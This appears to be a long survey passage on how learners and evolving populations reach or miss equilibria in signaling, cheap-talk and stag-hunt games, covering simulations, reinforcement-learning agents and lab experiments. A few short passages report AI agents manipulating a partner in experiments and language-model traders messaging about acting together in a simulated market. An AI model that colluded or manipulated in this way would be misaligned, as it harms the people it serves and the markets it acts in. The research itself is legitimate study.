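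Every justified communication equilibrium also passes the Intuitive Criterion. If all types rank the receiver's possible responses in the same order, justified communication equilibrium often selects the Riley outcome, the separating equilibrium that rare mistakes favor in some markets. In other games, learning can preserve equilibria that stricter traditional tests exclude. Those tests assume the receiver's response fits a single belief, but newcomers and experienced receivers may respond differently to the same signal.

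The concept excludes nothing when free messages are the sender's only signals, as in Lewis signaling games. An older test for such games, from *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, assumes that the players already share a language, and in some games no equilibrium passes it.

### When receivers see too few experiments

Without initial trust, suspicion can survive even if senders are extremely patient. In the online appendix to *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, Clark and Fudenberg describe a game that we can again read as one between provers and judges. A correct prover who uses an unusual argument gets 1 if the judge accepts it and −1 if not, while a wrong prover who uses it gets −1 either way. Only correct provers could want to use the argument, so the Intuitive Criterion excludes the equilibrium in which nobody does. But learning can still lead to that equilibrium if all judges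 reject the first unusual argument they meet, whatever message comes with it.

The reason is that few judges see an experiment. Suppose each prover plays 10,000 rounds, half of the provers are correct, and each correct prover tries the unusual argument 50 times. A judge who also plays 10,000 rounds sees about 25 of these trials, enough to change its mind. A judge who plays 100 rounds sees 0.25 on average, so most judges see none and keep their initial suspicion. Provers then learn, correctly, that judges reject unusual arguments. Judges who knew the provers' payoffs would accept the unusual argument at once in this game, but Clark and Fudenberg point out that the problem can return in a modified version of the game.

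In Fudenberg and He's main model, senders and receivers have equally long lives, so receivers see enough experiments. Their result also holds if players start with different beliefs, or if some senders can watch other matches. But they don't know whether it holds if players' patience grows faster than their lifespans, because many senders might then still be experimenting. The result also requires receivers to learn each sender's type after the round. If they learn neither the type nor their own payoff, many more outcomes can persist.

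Finally, senders in these models keep the same type for life. A prover that answers some questions correctly and others wrongly doesn't fit this assumption. In the three-player example with δ = 0.92, the wrong prover never discovered that the judge had begun to accept unusual arguments. A prover that gave both kinds of answer would learn this when it answered correctly and could exploit it when it was wrong. Fudenberg and He leave the case of changing types to future work.

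## Computer simulations: how large the basins are

Partial pooling can trap learners with common interests, but the proofs don't show how often. To estimate this, researchers run many simulated populations or pairs of learners and count how many end in each kind of equilibrium. The counts depend on the starting points, the length of the runs and the definition of success.

### Populations with common interests

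Huttegger and colleagues drew random starting shares for the strategies in Lewis signaling games with equally likely states and ran the replicator dynamics in discrete generations. With two states, every run ended in a signaling system. With three, about 4.7% of the starts led to partial pooling, each at a different point. They do not report the number of starts, so we can't calculate a margin of error. When they added mutation at a rate of 0.1% or 1%, every run of the three-state game ended close to a signaling system.

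They also simulated finite populations using a version of the Moran process with separate populations of senders and receivers. Without mutation, the runs continued until each population was uniform. With mutation, they lasted for 100 steps per member, and a run counted as a success if the average payoff was above 0.85. The table gives the share of successful runs in the three-state game. Each entry is based on 1,000 runs, or 500 for the largest populations with mutation.

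| Members in each population | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Small populations do worse because useful strategies can die out by chance before they spread. With 100 members and 27 strategies, each strategy starts with fewer than four users on average. Mutation brings lost strategies back, but it also causes errors. In the successful runs, the average payoff was about 0.98 with 1% mutation and 0.91 with 5%.

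### Urn learners with common interests

Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran 1,000 pairs of urn learners for a million rounds in each of several games. Every urn started with one ball of each color. A run counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of its million rounds succeeded. The failure rate was 9.6% with three equally likely states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight.

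The figure for eight states doesn't fit the 80% cutoff. According to Barrett's breakdown, 59.4% of runs had a success rate below 87.5%, and only 4.6% were below 75%. With eight states, the mildest form of partial pooling succeeds 7/8 (87.5%) of the time, so most of the failed runs were probably approaching that level. Failures therefore become more common as the number of states grows, but they usually reduce the payoff by less. With three states, a failure reduces the players' payoff by a third of the maximum.

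Unlike the 4.7% above, these rates are not shares of starting points, since all of Barrett's pairs started with identical urns.

A million rounds seems long enough to show where most runs are heading. With four states, 95% of runs were below the cutoff after 1,000 rounds, 32% after 10,000, 23% after 100,000 and 22% after a million. In smaller batches of 100 runs, 17% were still below it after 10 million rounds and 19% after 100 million, and chance alone could explain the differences among these last three figures. But slow runs can still look like failures. Even in the two-state game, where urn learners succeed with probability one, three of 1,000 runs were below 80% after a million rounds, though all three later approached a signaling system.

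Barrett never saw a run settle below a success rate of 1/2, and conjectured that no run could if there are at least as many signals as states. Hu and colleagues' later theorem implies that this can happen with five or more states, so such outcomes must be rare.

Unequal probabilities have a much larger effect. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times for each of five distributions, again for a million rounds:

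| Probabilities of the three states | Signaling system | Partial pooling | Receiver always picks the likeliest act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 63% | 37% |

Having more signals than states makes failure less likely, because each extra signal gives the players another chance to cover a state that lacks one. In batches of 200 runs with three states, the failure rate fell from 12% with three signals to 1.5% with four and zero with five. With four states, it fell from 18.5% with four signals to 3% with five and 1.5% with six.

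Barrett also replaced the single sender with two senders who both see the state but have only two signals each, so the receiver has to combine their signals to distinguish four states. Of 2,000 runs, 26.9% failed, slightly more than with one sender and four signals.

### Punishment and forgetting

Because urn learners get stuck when balls from old successes accumulate, Barrett let players remove balls after a failure, always leaving at least one of each color. Each entry in the table comes from 1,000 runs of a million rounds. The cutoffs are 80% for four states and 87.5% for eight.

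| Balls added after a success / removed after a failure | Four states: runs above the cutoff | Eight states: runs above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 78% | 41% |
| 3 / 1 | 90% | 77% |
| 2 / 1 | 96% | 89% |
| 1 / 1 | 99% | 19% |
| 1 / 2 | 76% | – |

Removing one ball for each one added works best with four states and worst with eight. With eight states, seven out of eight early guesses are wrong, so punishment can remove the balls added after a success before the players repeat it.

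Random memory, which multiplies the number of balls of each color by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after every round, also removed the trap. All 100 runs with three, four and eight states approached perfect signaling within a million rounds. Adding random errors to the sender's signals did not help. Barrett concludes that the disturbance has to grow with the contents of the urns, because otherwise accumulated experience soon outweighs it.

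*The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) tested three more forgetful rules. Under the first, which psychologists had fitted to human behavior, a player judges each payoff against a reference point that moves with past payoffs, so a player used to success experiences a failure as a loss. Old experience also fades by a fixed fraction each round.

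Barrett and Zollman tried this rule on the hardest distribution above, where one state occurs 80% of the time. They ran 1,000 pairs for a million rounds at each rate of forgetting, and counted a success rate below 93% as a failure. When experience faded by 0.1% per round, 36% of runs failed. At 1%, none failed, and the average success rate was 98.6%. At 30%, still no runs failed, but the average fell to 93.7%, because players who forget that quickly also lose track of what works.

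The second rule replaces the accumulated reward with a moving average and converts it to probabilities with a softmax. A parameter λ sets how strongly differences in past payoffs affect the choice. The simulations used three equally likely states and 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds, and a run succeeded if it reached 99% accuracy. At λ = 5, no run succeeded, because the players kept choosing almost at random. At λ = 10, between 51% and 99.9% of runs succeeded, and the share was higher when the average gave more weight to recent payoffs. At λ = 25, at least 96% of runs succeeded.

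Under the third rule, a player repeats a choice that has just succeeded in the same situation and picks at random after a failure. Barrett and Zollman prove that players who follow this rule always reach a signaling system eventually, for any number of states and any state probabilities. If two states share a signal, the receiver must be wrong in at least one of them, and the sender may then switch to an unused signal for that state. Once each state has its own signal, the receiver can correct the remaining wrong acts one at a time. The players stop changing only when they reach a signaling system, because every other combination of strategies sometimes fails.

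However, a single accidental error can break up the finished code. And if the players always switch to the other option after a failure, instead of choosing at random, two-state games that don't start in a signaling system never reach one.

### Spence's job market

In Spence's job-market game, workers know their own ability and employers do not. Education doesn't raise ability, but it costs able workers less. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner 2013) studies a version in which a worker is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, and employers do best by paying workers exactly what they are worth. An education of level e costs e to a less able worker and e/2 to an able one.

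Wagner simplifies the game to a single level of education. A worker either never gets educated, always gets educated, or gets educated only if able, which is the honest plan. An employer either ignores education and pays everyone the average, or trusts it and pays 2 to educated workers and 1 to others.

Suppose half of all workers are able. If e is between 1 and 2, education costs low-ability workers more than the 1 they could gain from it, so there is a separating equilibrium. There is also a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody gets educated and employers ignore education. Both equilibria are strict, so populations that start close enough to either one will reach it.

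The separating equilibrium is hard to reach from a random start. Employers gain from trusting education only while more than half of the workers follow the honest plan, which happens a quarter of the time if we draw the shares of the three plans at random. The honest plan beats never getting educated only while more than a fraction e/2 of employers trust education, or 75% at e = 1.5. Populations that miss these thresholds at first can still meet them later, but the basin of the separating equilibrium was small in Wagner's simulations, which used 1,000 random starts for each cost.

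If e is below 1, honest signaling breaks down and a hybrid equilibrium appears. At e = 0.5, all able workers and half of the less able ones get educated, and half of the employers trust education. If more of the less able workers copy the able ones, employers stop trusting education, copying is no longer worthwhile, and employers can come to trust education again.

Under the replicator dynamics, populations that start near the hybrid equilibrium spiral toward states where every able worker gets educated, and then circle the equilibrium forever. Wagner proves that the equilibrium is only weakly stable, meaning that populations starting nearby stay nearby. Under the best-response dynamics, where a small share of players switches to the current best reply at each moment, nearby populations settle at the equilibrium.

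At every cost Wagner tested, the hybrid equilibrium and the cycles around it had a larger basin than the separating equilibrium in the costlier version of the game. This also held when a single game offered both equilibria, with one level of education costing less than 1 and another costing 1.025, barely enough to keep less able workers honest. Most starting points in that game led to the hybrid or to pooling. When both levels were costly enough to allow honesty, the less costly one, which gives the Riley outcome, had the larger basin. Rare mistakes also favor the Riley outcome in some markets.

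Restricting employers to two wage rules lets the hybrid equilibrium exist at lower education costs than in Spence's original game. In the original, employers pay educated workers their expected ability. Less able workers are then indifferent to education only if that wage is 1 + e, so the share of able workers among the educated must be e. Since all able workers get educated, this share can't be lower than their share of all workers, which is one half in the example. For e below 0.5, the hybrid equilibrium therefore exists only in the simplified game. Best-response learners reach it from nearly every start when e is low, so that result depends on the restriction.

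### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Biologists study a similar conflict between a begging child and a parent. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991, the child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can beg, which lowers its payoff by c, or stay silent, and the parent then gives it food or keeps the food. Without food, a needy child's payoff falls by a and a healthy child's by a smaller amount b. Giving food lowers the parent's payoff by d. Because they are related, each also adds k times the other's payoff to its own.

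Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5. The parent loses 0.3 by feeding a child and gains 0.45 if the child is needy but only 0.2 if it is healthy, so it wants to feed only needy children. A healthy child gains 0.4 from the food and loses 0.15 because the parent is worse off, so it will beg if begging gets it fed and reduces its payoff by less than 0.25. For a needy child, which gains 0.9 from the food, the limit is 0.75. Honest begging is therefore an equilibrium only if c, the payoff lost by begging, is between 0.25 and 0.75.

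If c is only 0.1 and 30% of children are needy, there is a hybrid equilibrium. All needy children beg, as do 64% of healthy ones, and parents feed 40% of those that beg. A begging child is then needy with probability 0.4, which leaves parents indifferent between feeding it and not.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, estimated the basins for 1,000 random sets of payoffs that allow honest begging. For each set, they drew 1,000 random starts and ran the replicator dynamics for 10,000 discrete generations. In almost half of the games, the basin of honest begging was extremely small, and it tended to shrink as begging reduced the beggar's payoff more. They also ran another 1,000 games with a hybrid equilibrium for 50,000 generations. Populations reached the hybrid much more often than they had reached honest begging,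 and most often when begging reduced the payoff by a small amount that was not close to zero.

Kane and Zollman then gave children both a low-cost and a high-cost signal for begging, so that honest and hybrid equilibria existed in the same game. In the vast majority of 1,000 such games, more starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium than to the honest one. The honest equilibrium drew more starting points only when both signals had very low costs.

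This extended 2010 work by Huttegger and Zollman, who found the same ranking for particular payoffs, as well as cases in which pooling was more likely than honest begging. According to Kane and Zollman, a 2013 paper by Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger showed that hybrid equilibria exist in several other games with partly conflicting interests. That paper also warned that a hybrid equilibrium can look like noisy honest signaling unless researchers use the right statistical tests.

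A more recent simulation, *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action. In each experiment, the beggar was either always needy or never needy, so a signal had nothing to reveal. With suitable learning settings, the most common strategy among beggars in 1,000 runs of 500 rounds was never to signal. This result doesn't tell us how often honest or hybrid signaling would develop when need varies.

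### Fully opposed interests

If the receiver always wants to match the state and the sender always wants to prevent this, signals carry no information in equilibrium. But populations may never reach an equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Wagner found chaotic motion under the replicator dynamics in such a game. The populations' strategies keep changing without settling or repeating, and small differences in where they start grow over time. Receivers learn to read the senders' current code, senders move away from it, and receivers have to learn again.

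Signals carry information during this chase because some codes are temporarily more common than others. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and 70% of senders use one code while 30% use the opposite one. A signal then raises the probability of one state from 50% to 70%. This is about 0.12 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect code, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities before and after the signal.

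Receivers don't profit from this information in the long run. Those who ignore all signals always earn the same average payoff. If their share of the population never falls below some fixed minimum, they can't keep earning less than the population average, and they can't keep earning more, since they would then take over. Over a long period, the average receiver therefore earns exactly what they do. Receivers gain while they can read the current code and lose as much when they misread the next one.

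### Why gradient learners miss the hybrid equilibrium

The large basins of hybrid equilibria seem to conflict with Sahitaj and colleagues' experiments, where gradient ascent, mirror ascent and PPO never settled at a hybrid equilibrium, even when they started near one. Huttegger and colleagues report that a small amount of mutation is enough to make the hybrid equilibrium fully stable under the continuous-time replicator dynamics, so nearby populations spiral into it.

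The games are unlikely to explain the difference, because incentives push the players around the equilibrium in both Spence's game and Sahitaj and colleagues' price-war game. Sampling noise isn't the main cause either, because only PPO learned from samples.

The results conflict partly because the studies measure success differently. Wagner counts populations that circle the hybrid equilibrium forever as part of its basin, while Sahitaj and colleagues require a run to end within 0.01 of it. The replicator dynamics without mutation would usually fail that test too.

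The size of the learning steps also matters. In continuous time, populations can follow a closed curve around the equilibrium. A discrete learner moves in a straight line in the current direction, so each step ends slightly outside the curve. One example is Spence's game with e = 0.5 and half of the workers able, leaving out workers who never get educated. Near the equilibrium, one cycle takes about 50 units of time. The learners' distance from the equilibrium grows by about 48% per cycle if they update once per unit, and by about 4% if they update ten times per unit.

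Mutation pulls the populations back toward the equilibrium. With a mutation rate ε on both sides, this pull is stronger than the outward drift only if the step size is below about 256ε. At 0.1% mutation, learners would settle with steps of 0.1 but not with steps of 1. Optimistic mirror ascent, the only algorithm that reached the hybrid equilibrium, gets a similar pull from its look-ahead step. Close to the equilibrium, it moves inward about as fast as ordinary mirror ascent moves outward.

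The gradient learners therefore most likely fail because they take finite steps without enough damping. One could test this by adding mutation to the same algorithms and varying the step size.

### What a basin share means

A basin's share of starting points is the probability of reaching its equilibrium only if all starting points are equally likely. Under that assumption, the most common of the 27 strategies in the three-state Lewis game has an average initial share of 14%, and the chance that any strategy starts with a majority is about one in 2.5 million. The 4.7% figure therefore describes populations that start with almost no conventions.

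The shares also depend on which strategies the modeler includes. In Spence's game with three plans for workers, the honest plan has a majority in a quarter of random starts. Adding a fourth plan, even one that would never benefit any worker, would lower this to an eighth.

Real senders and receivers have usually learned something before the game starts. People who introduce a new signal often share a language already, and a language model has learned from human text before anyone trains it as a prover. If this earlier learning puts all their starting points in one basin, they will almost certainly reach its equilibrium, even if the basin covers only a small share of all possible starting points.

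Krieger (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, criticizes ranking equilibria by basin volume and instead measures how common each language is in noisy finite populations. In twelve games with three states and three words, speakers want a reaction at least as strong as the one that is best for listeners. After 1,000 generations with a mutation rate of 0.1%, most speakers used three words when this conflict of interest was slight, two when it was moderate and one when it was severe. The most common languages were typically the most informative ones possible in equilibrium. But every run started with a perfectly informative language, so the results show how much of an existing language survives such a conflict, not how likely a language is to develop from nothing.

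## Learning algorithms in cheap-talk and coordination games

### The Crawford-Sobel game

In the games so far, the sender and receiver have disagreed about which of a few acts the receiver should choose. Many disagreements are a matter of degree. A prover might know how likely its answer is to be correct and want the judge to trust it slightly more than that. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel described a game of this kind in 1982. The sender sees a number θ between 0 and 1 and sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses a number a. Their payoffs are

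receiver: −(a − θ)²

sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants to match θ, while the sender wants a number that is higher by b, the sender's bias.

If b is positive, exact reports can't be an equilibrium, because the sender would exaggerate if the receiver believed them. But messages can still reveal roughly where θ lies by dividing the range into intervals. In equilibrium, the receiver chooses the average of the interval indicated by the message, and a sender at the border between two intervals must like both messages equally. If all values of θ are equally likely, this makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, so fewer intervals fit as b grows. N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, so messages carry no information once b reaches 1/4.

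Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, use a version with six equally likely numbers: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Suppose b = 0.12. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender who saw 0.2 would want the receiver to choose 0.32, and would report 0.4 because that is closer. Four ways of grouping neighboring numbers are equilibria:

| Groups that share a message | Receiver's choices | Receiver's average loss |
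|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0.2, 0.4 / 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.017 |
| 0, 0.2 / 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.037 |
| 0 / 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.6 | 0.067 |
| All six together | 0.5 | 0.117 |

In the first of these, a sender who sees 0.4 wants 0.52. Its own group's message leads to 0.3 and the next group's leads to 0.8, which is further from 0.52, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The three groups remain an equilibrium up to b = 0.15. Two groups are possible up to b = 0.3, and above that the only equilibrium is pooling.

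The sender's average loss is always b² more than the receiver's, because the receiver's choices are right on average. So both players prefer the most informative equilibrium.

### Two learners

Condorelli and Furlan let two reinforcement learners play this game. The sender keeps an estimated payoff for each message in each state, and the receiver keeps one for each choice after each message. After every round, each player moves the estimate for what it just did 10% of the way toward the payoff it received. A softmax turns the estimates into probabilities, and a temperature parameter sets how often the players try options that look worse. The temperature falls toward zero, so the players gradually stop experimenting. They don't remember earlier rounds, so neither can punish the other for exaggerating or for ignoring a message.

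They ran 1,000 pairs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. All runs settled, most in a Nash equilibrium. Even at the levels where play was furthest from equilibrium, a player could gain only about 0.00085 on average by switching to a best reply.

For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium or the second-best one. At b = 0.12, these are the first two rows of the table. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that learners drop to the second-best equilibrium when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between the two. The sender's average preference doesn't change with b, since it loses the same extra b² in both equilibria, but its preference in particular states does. As b approaches 0.15, a sender who sees 0.4 becomes indifferent between the answers 0.3 and 0.8, and a little noise is enough to blur the border between the groups.

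At lower biases, the learners ended up further from the best equilibrium. Full revelation is an equilibrium up to b = 0.1, but the learners reached it only when b was almost zero. By about b = 0.05, they were already playing the three-group equilibrium. Lowering the temperature more slowly brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

In one variation, where low numbers were more likely than high ones, the receiver could earn less than it would have by ignoring all messages, while the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this.

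### A learning sender with a receiver who always keeps up

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replace the learning receiver with one who knows the sender's current message probabilities and always chooses the best reply to them. The sender is a Q-learner that learns much as before but never stops experimenting entirely. The simulations have 21 states, and at least 0.1% of messages stay random.

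Without bias, pooling can't last. Suppose the sender sends one message slightly more often when θ is 0.2. The receiver can adjust its choice by any small amount, so it answers that message with a slightly lower number. This makes the message more rewarding at 0.2 and less rewarding at 0.8, which strengthens the sender's habit. A receiver with only two acts may do best to ignore such weak evidence, as in the earlier game where one state is more likely.

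Calvano and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes are the equilibria with three properties:

- States that share a message are neighbors.
- Neighboring groups differ in size by at most one state.
- The middle state shares its messages with no other state.

The second property follows from the sender's incentives. If a group of five bordered a group of two, the sender in the larger group's border state would be closer to the smaller group's answer and would switch to its message. The third comes from unused messages. The sender sends these only in random experiments, so they give the receiver no information and it answers them with 0.5, which is what a sender in the middle state wants.

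These properties limit how much information can be lost. With 21 states, the least informative stable outcome has groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 states. The receiver's average loss is about 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 without messages, so the players get 98% of the possible gain. This minimum share approaches 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 runs that started from pooling, the players got between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible gain.

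But no run ended in full revelation, even those that started there, because the receiver allows for the sender's random experiments. Suppose the sender reports the state exactly, except for 10% of messages that it picks at random. The receiver then answers the message for 0.2 with 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. The message for 0.15 gets the answer 0.185, which is closer to 0.2, so the sender learns to exaggerate toward the ends of the range. States near the ends begin to share messages. At the final rate of 0.1% the distortion is far too small to matter, but by then the sender may be in an equilibrium with shared messages that it has no reason to leave. When the temperature instead fell very slowly to a very low level, the sender nearly always found full revelation.

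Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is stable when the sender's bias is more than half the gap between neighboring states. In the six-state example with b = 0.12, the best equilibrium needs only three of the six messages. If the sender leaves the others unused, the receiver answers them with 0.5. A sender that sees 0.4 wants 0.52 but has been getting 0.3, so it switches to an unused message and the equilibrium breaks up. If the sender uses the extra messages as synonyms, small differences in how it uses them grow, as they do under pooling.

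In the simulations with bias, the sender grouped the highest states stably, using one message for each group, while the code for the lower states kept changing. In each lower state, the sender learned to use the message for a higher state. This left the lowest message almost unused, so the receiver began to answer it with about 0.5. The sender then started using it in states near the middle, and the process repeated.

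At any moment, however, most of the lower states were easy to tell apart and the receiver always knew the current code, so it lost less than in the best equilibrium. The sender also did better, because its average loss is still only b² more than the receiver's. Each exaggeration gives the sender a brief gain, which the receiver's adjustment then removes without destroying the information.

### Why the two studies disagree

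The most likely explanation is how the receiver treats unused messages. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, experimentation dies out, and the receiver's answers to unused messages stop changing. Those answers end up not attracting the sender, so an equilibrium can last. Calvano and colleagues' receiver always gives an answer near 0.5 to an unused message, and the sender keeps trying it.

The receiver's speed may matter too. Calvano and colleagues show that their results also hold if the receiver learns, as long as it eventually learns much faster than the sender. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, both players learn at the same rate. Keeping a small share of random messages in those simulations, and then varying the receiver's learning rate, would separate the two explanations.

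The high payoffs in the cycles depend on how fast the receiver adapts. In the chaotic evolutionary models with opposed interests, receivers lost as much by misreading each new code as they had gained from the old one. Calvano and colleagues model a receiver that never misreads a code, but they conjecture that a receiver slower than the sender would get less information, and that communication might collapse into pooling.

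When there was a bias, more experimentation also moved two learners toward the best equilibrium in one study, but in the other it lowered the payoff of a sender who faced a best-responding receiver. A developer who doesn't know whether the sender is biased therefore can't assume that more experimentation will improve communication.

### Neural networks that ignore the channel

Neural network agents often fail to start communicating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches the pooling equilibrium, which economists call babbling, with the common problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning of agents ignoring the communication channel.

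*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains why agents with a common interest can get stuck with meaningless messages. If a listener has a single best action without messages, it should ignore messages that are only slightly informative, as in the two-state game where one state is likelier. Developers also often reward random behavior to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker further toward meaningless messages.

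To fix this, they add one or both of two training objectives. "Positive signaling" rewards the speaker for using varied messages overall while being more predictable in any given situation. "Positive listening" rewards the listener for acting differently when it sees the messages than it would without them. Neither objective specifies what a message should mean.

In the first test, each agent saw a handwritten digit and the listener had to name the sum. A listener who ignores messages succeeds 10% of the time. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find a treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but not easily find it. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 runs, and a run counts as successful if the agents clearly did better than they could without messages.

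| Added objectives | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signaling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

With positive listening, the speaker's potential gain from communicating rose before the listener's, while with positive signaling the listener's rose first. This supports the idea that each objective gives the other agent a reason to learn. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener didn't help, since a speaker can influence the listener without making its messages depend on what it sees.

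Agents trained with these objectives learn to communicate, but only partially. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the agent that could see the treasure reported only whether it was in the rightmost of four tunnels, which resembles partial pooling.

Agents can also earn high rewards or send informative messages without sharing a language. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found agents whose messages predicted their own next action but had no effect on other agents. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), about 40% of two-agent experiments ended with high rewards even though the agents interpreted the signals differently. This can happen if each agent interprets its partner's signals correctly but would misinterpret its own. When a third agent joined these experiments, the rewards scattered around chance level.

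### Neural networks with partly opposed interests

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) puts the Crawford-Sobel problem on a circle. The sender sees its own target, and the receiver's target is b degrees further around. Each player's loss is the angle between its target and the receiver's choice. Without communication, each player loses 90 degrees on average. Their interests coincide at b = 0 and are completely opposed at b = 180.

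Communication became less effective as b grew and was negligible from about 120 degrees. The agents' losses stayed fairly steady, but their strategies generally kept changing, which fits Calvano and colleagues' cycles better than Condorelli and Furlan's equilibria. For each b, however, the main results come from the best of 100 training configurations, so they show that communication is possible under a conflict of interest, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

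More informative messages can leave the sender worse off. When Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the fixed vocabulary with messages that could be any number, the receiver often found its own target almost exactly, even at b = 120 and 150. The sender then lost about b degrees, more than the 90 it would have lost by revealing nothing. They call this manipulation and reserve "communication" for cases where both agents benefit.

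Noukhovitch and colleagues also studied a negotiation in which two agents with different private values take turns proposing how to divide items. Without communication, the agent who moved first took nearly everything. When both could choose whether to reveal their proposals, the first mover learned to hide its proposals, while the other agent revealed much of what it proposed. The researchers then changed the rules so that the negotiation ended only when one agent repeated the other's last proposal. Under these rules, both agents did badly without communication, and they learned to use free messages in a way that raised both payoffs.

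Language models start with a shared language. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) gave two language-model traders in a simulated market a free message channel, which they used readily. Another model judged that 71% of the sampled messages were about acting together, but only 25% proposed trading less, while 44% proposed trading more. The proposals to trade less came mostly when the value the traders knew was zero and small orders were best anyway.

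### Stag hunts

Even without private information, policy gradient learners often miss the equilibrium that is best for everyone. In the stag hunt described earlier, a player does better by cooperating only if their partner cooperates with probability above 3/4. If both start below that level, both learn to play safe. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses this to derive an upper bound on the chance of reaching cooperation from random starting probabilities. For this game the bound is 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%. The actual chance is 12.5% if both players follow the exact gradient of their payoffs with respect to their own probability of cooperating, because they then learn to cooperate only when their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5.

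Tang and colleagues tested PPO in stag hunts where a player who cooperates alone gets between −5 and −100. Their limit falls from 27% to 2% as this penalty grows. PPO rarely reached cooperation in ten runs per game, and did so less often when the penalty was larger.

Changing the payoffs during training can help. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) reports that agents do better in stag hunts when they are *prosocial*, meaning that each receives the sum of both payoffs. Sharing payoffs always lowers the threshold for cooperation below 50%, and in the earlier game it lowers it from 75% to 37.5%. A mismatch now hurts both players equally, whichever of them cooperated, so the outcome with the higher total is also the less risky one to aim for.

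Tang and colleagues found that sharing payoffs was not enough in more complex games that unfold over time, so they trained agents on many versions of a game, each with random payoffs, then tested the resulting strategies in the original game and kept the best. For the simple stag hunt, they proved that training on N random versions produces the cooperative strategy with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is over 99% for ten versions.

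Another approach keeps the payoffs fixed and has agents account for how their behavior will change what their partner learns. Cooperating more now makes cooperation more attractive to the partner at its next update. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested this from a grid of 441 starting points. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of them, and the partner-aware method from 42.6%, which rose to 62.8% with a stronger correction for the partner's learning. Agents that considered only their own future learning got the same result as ordinary policy gradient.

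The correction also shifts the point where learning stops, so Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend turning it off once the agents are close to cooperating. Their results with neural networks were much weaker. In a cooperative cooking game, the partner-aware version had the highest average score, but most of it came from a single run, and under every method more than half of the runs scored zero.

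Risk aversion also affects which equilibrium learners reach. In a stag hunt played over several steps, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found that strongly risk-averse learners settled on the safe equilibrium, with a team payoff of about 20, while less risk-averse learners reached the cooperative one, with a payoff of about 60. But the less risk-averse learners' payoffs fell sharply when their partner began to behave unpredictably, whereas the strongly risk-averse learners' payoffs hardly changed.

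## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can also have people play these games and see which equilibria they reach. In a typical session, a dozen students play a signaling game at computers for money over a few dozen rounds. The signals are usually arbitrary symbols, so the players can't use the language they already share.

### How meaningless messages acquire meaning

In a 1998 experiment, Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle used a game with two equally likely states, two messages and two acts. Each of their 15 groups had six senders and six receivers, who started with no shared code and met a random partner in each of 20 rounds. If the receiver chose the correct act, both players had a 70% chance of winning a dollar; otherwise they won nothing. After each round, everyone saw all the senders' states and messages. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a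 survey of such experiments, reports that players succeeded 48% of the time in the first round, no better than guessing. The rate rose to 65% in the fifth round, 74% in the tenth and 95% in the last, when 11 of the 15 groups made no mistakes.

The messages in these rounds were called A and B, which might have given players a hint, so in a second stage the same message could appear as different symbols to different players. Three groups played the basic game in this form, starting with no communication and reaching 100% by round 20. But they had already practiced with A and B, so they knew a code was worth looking for.

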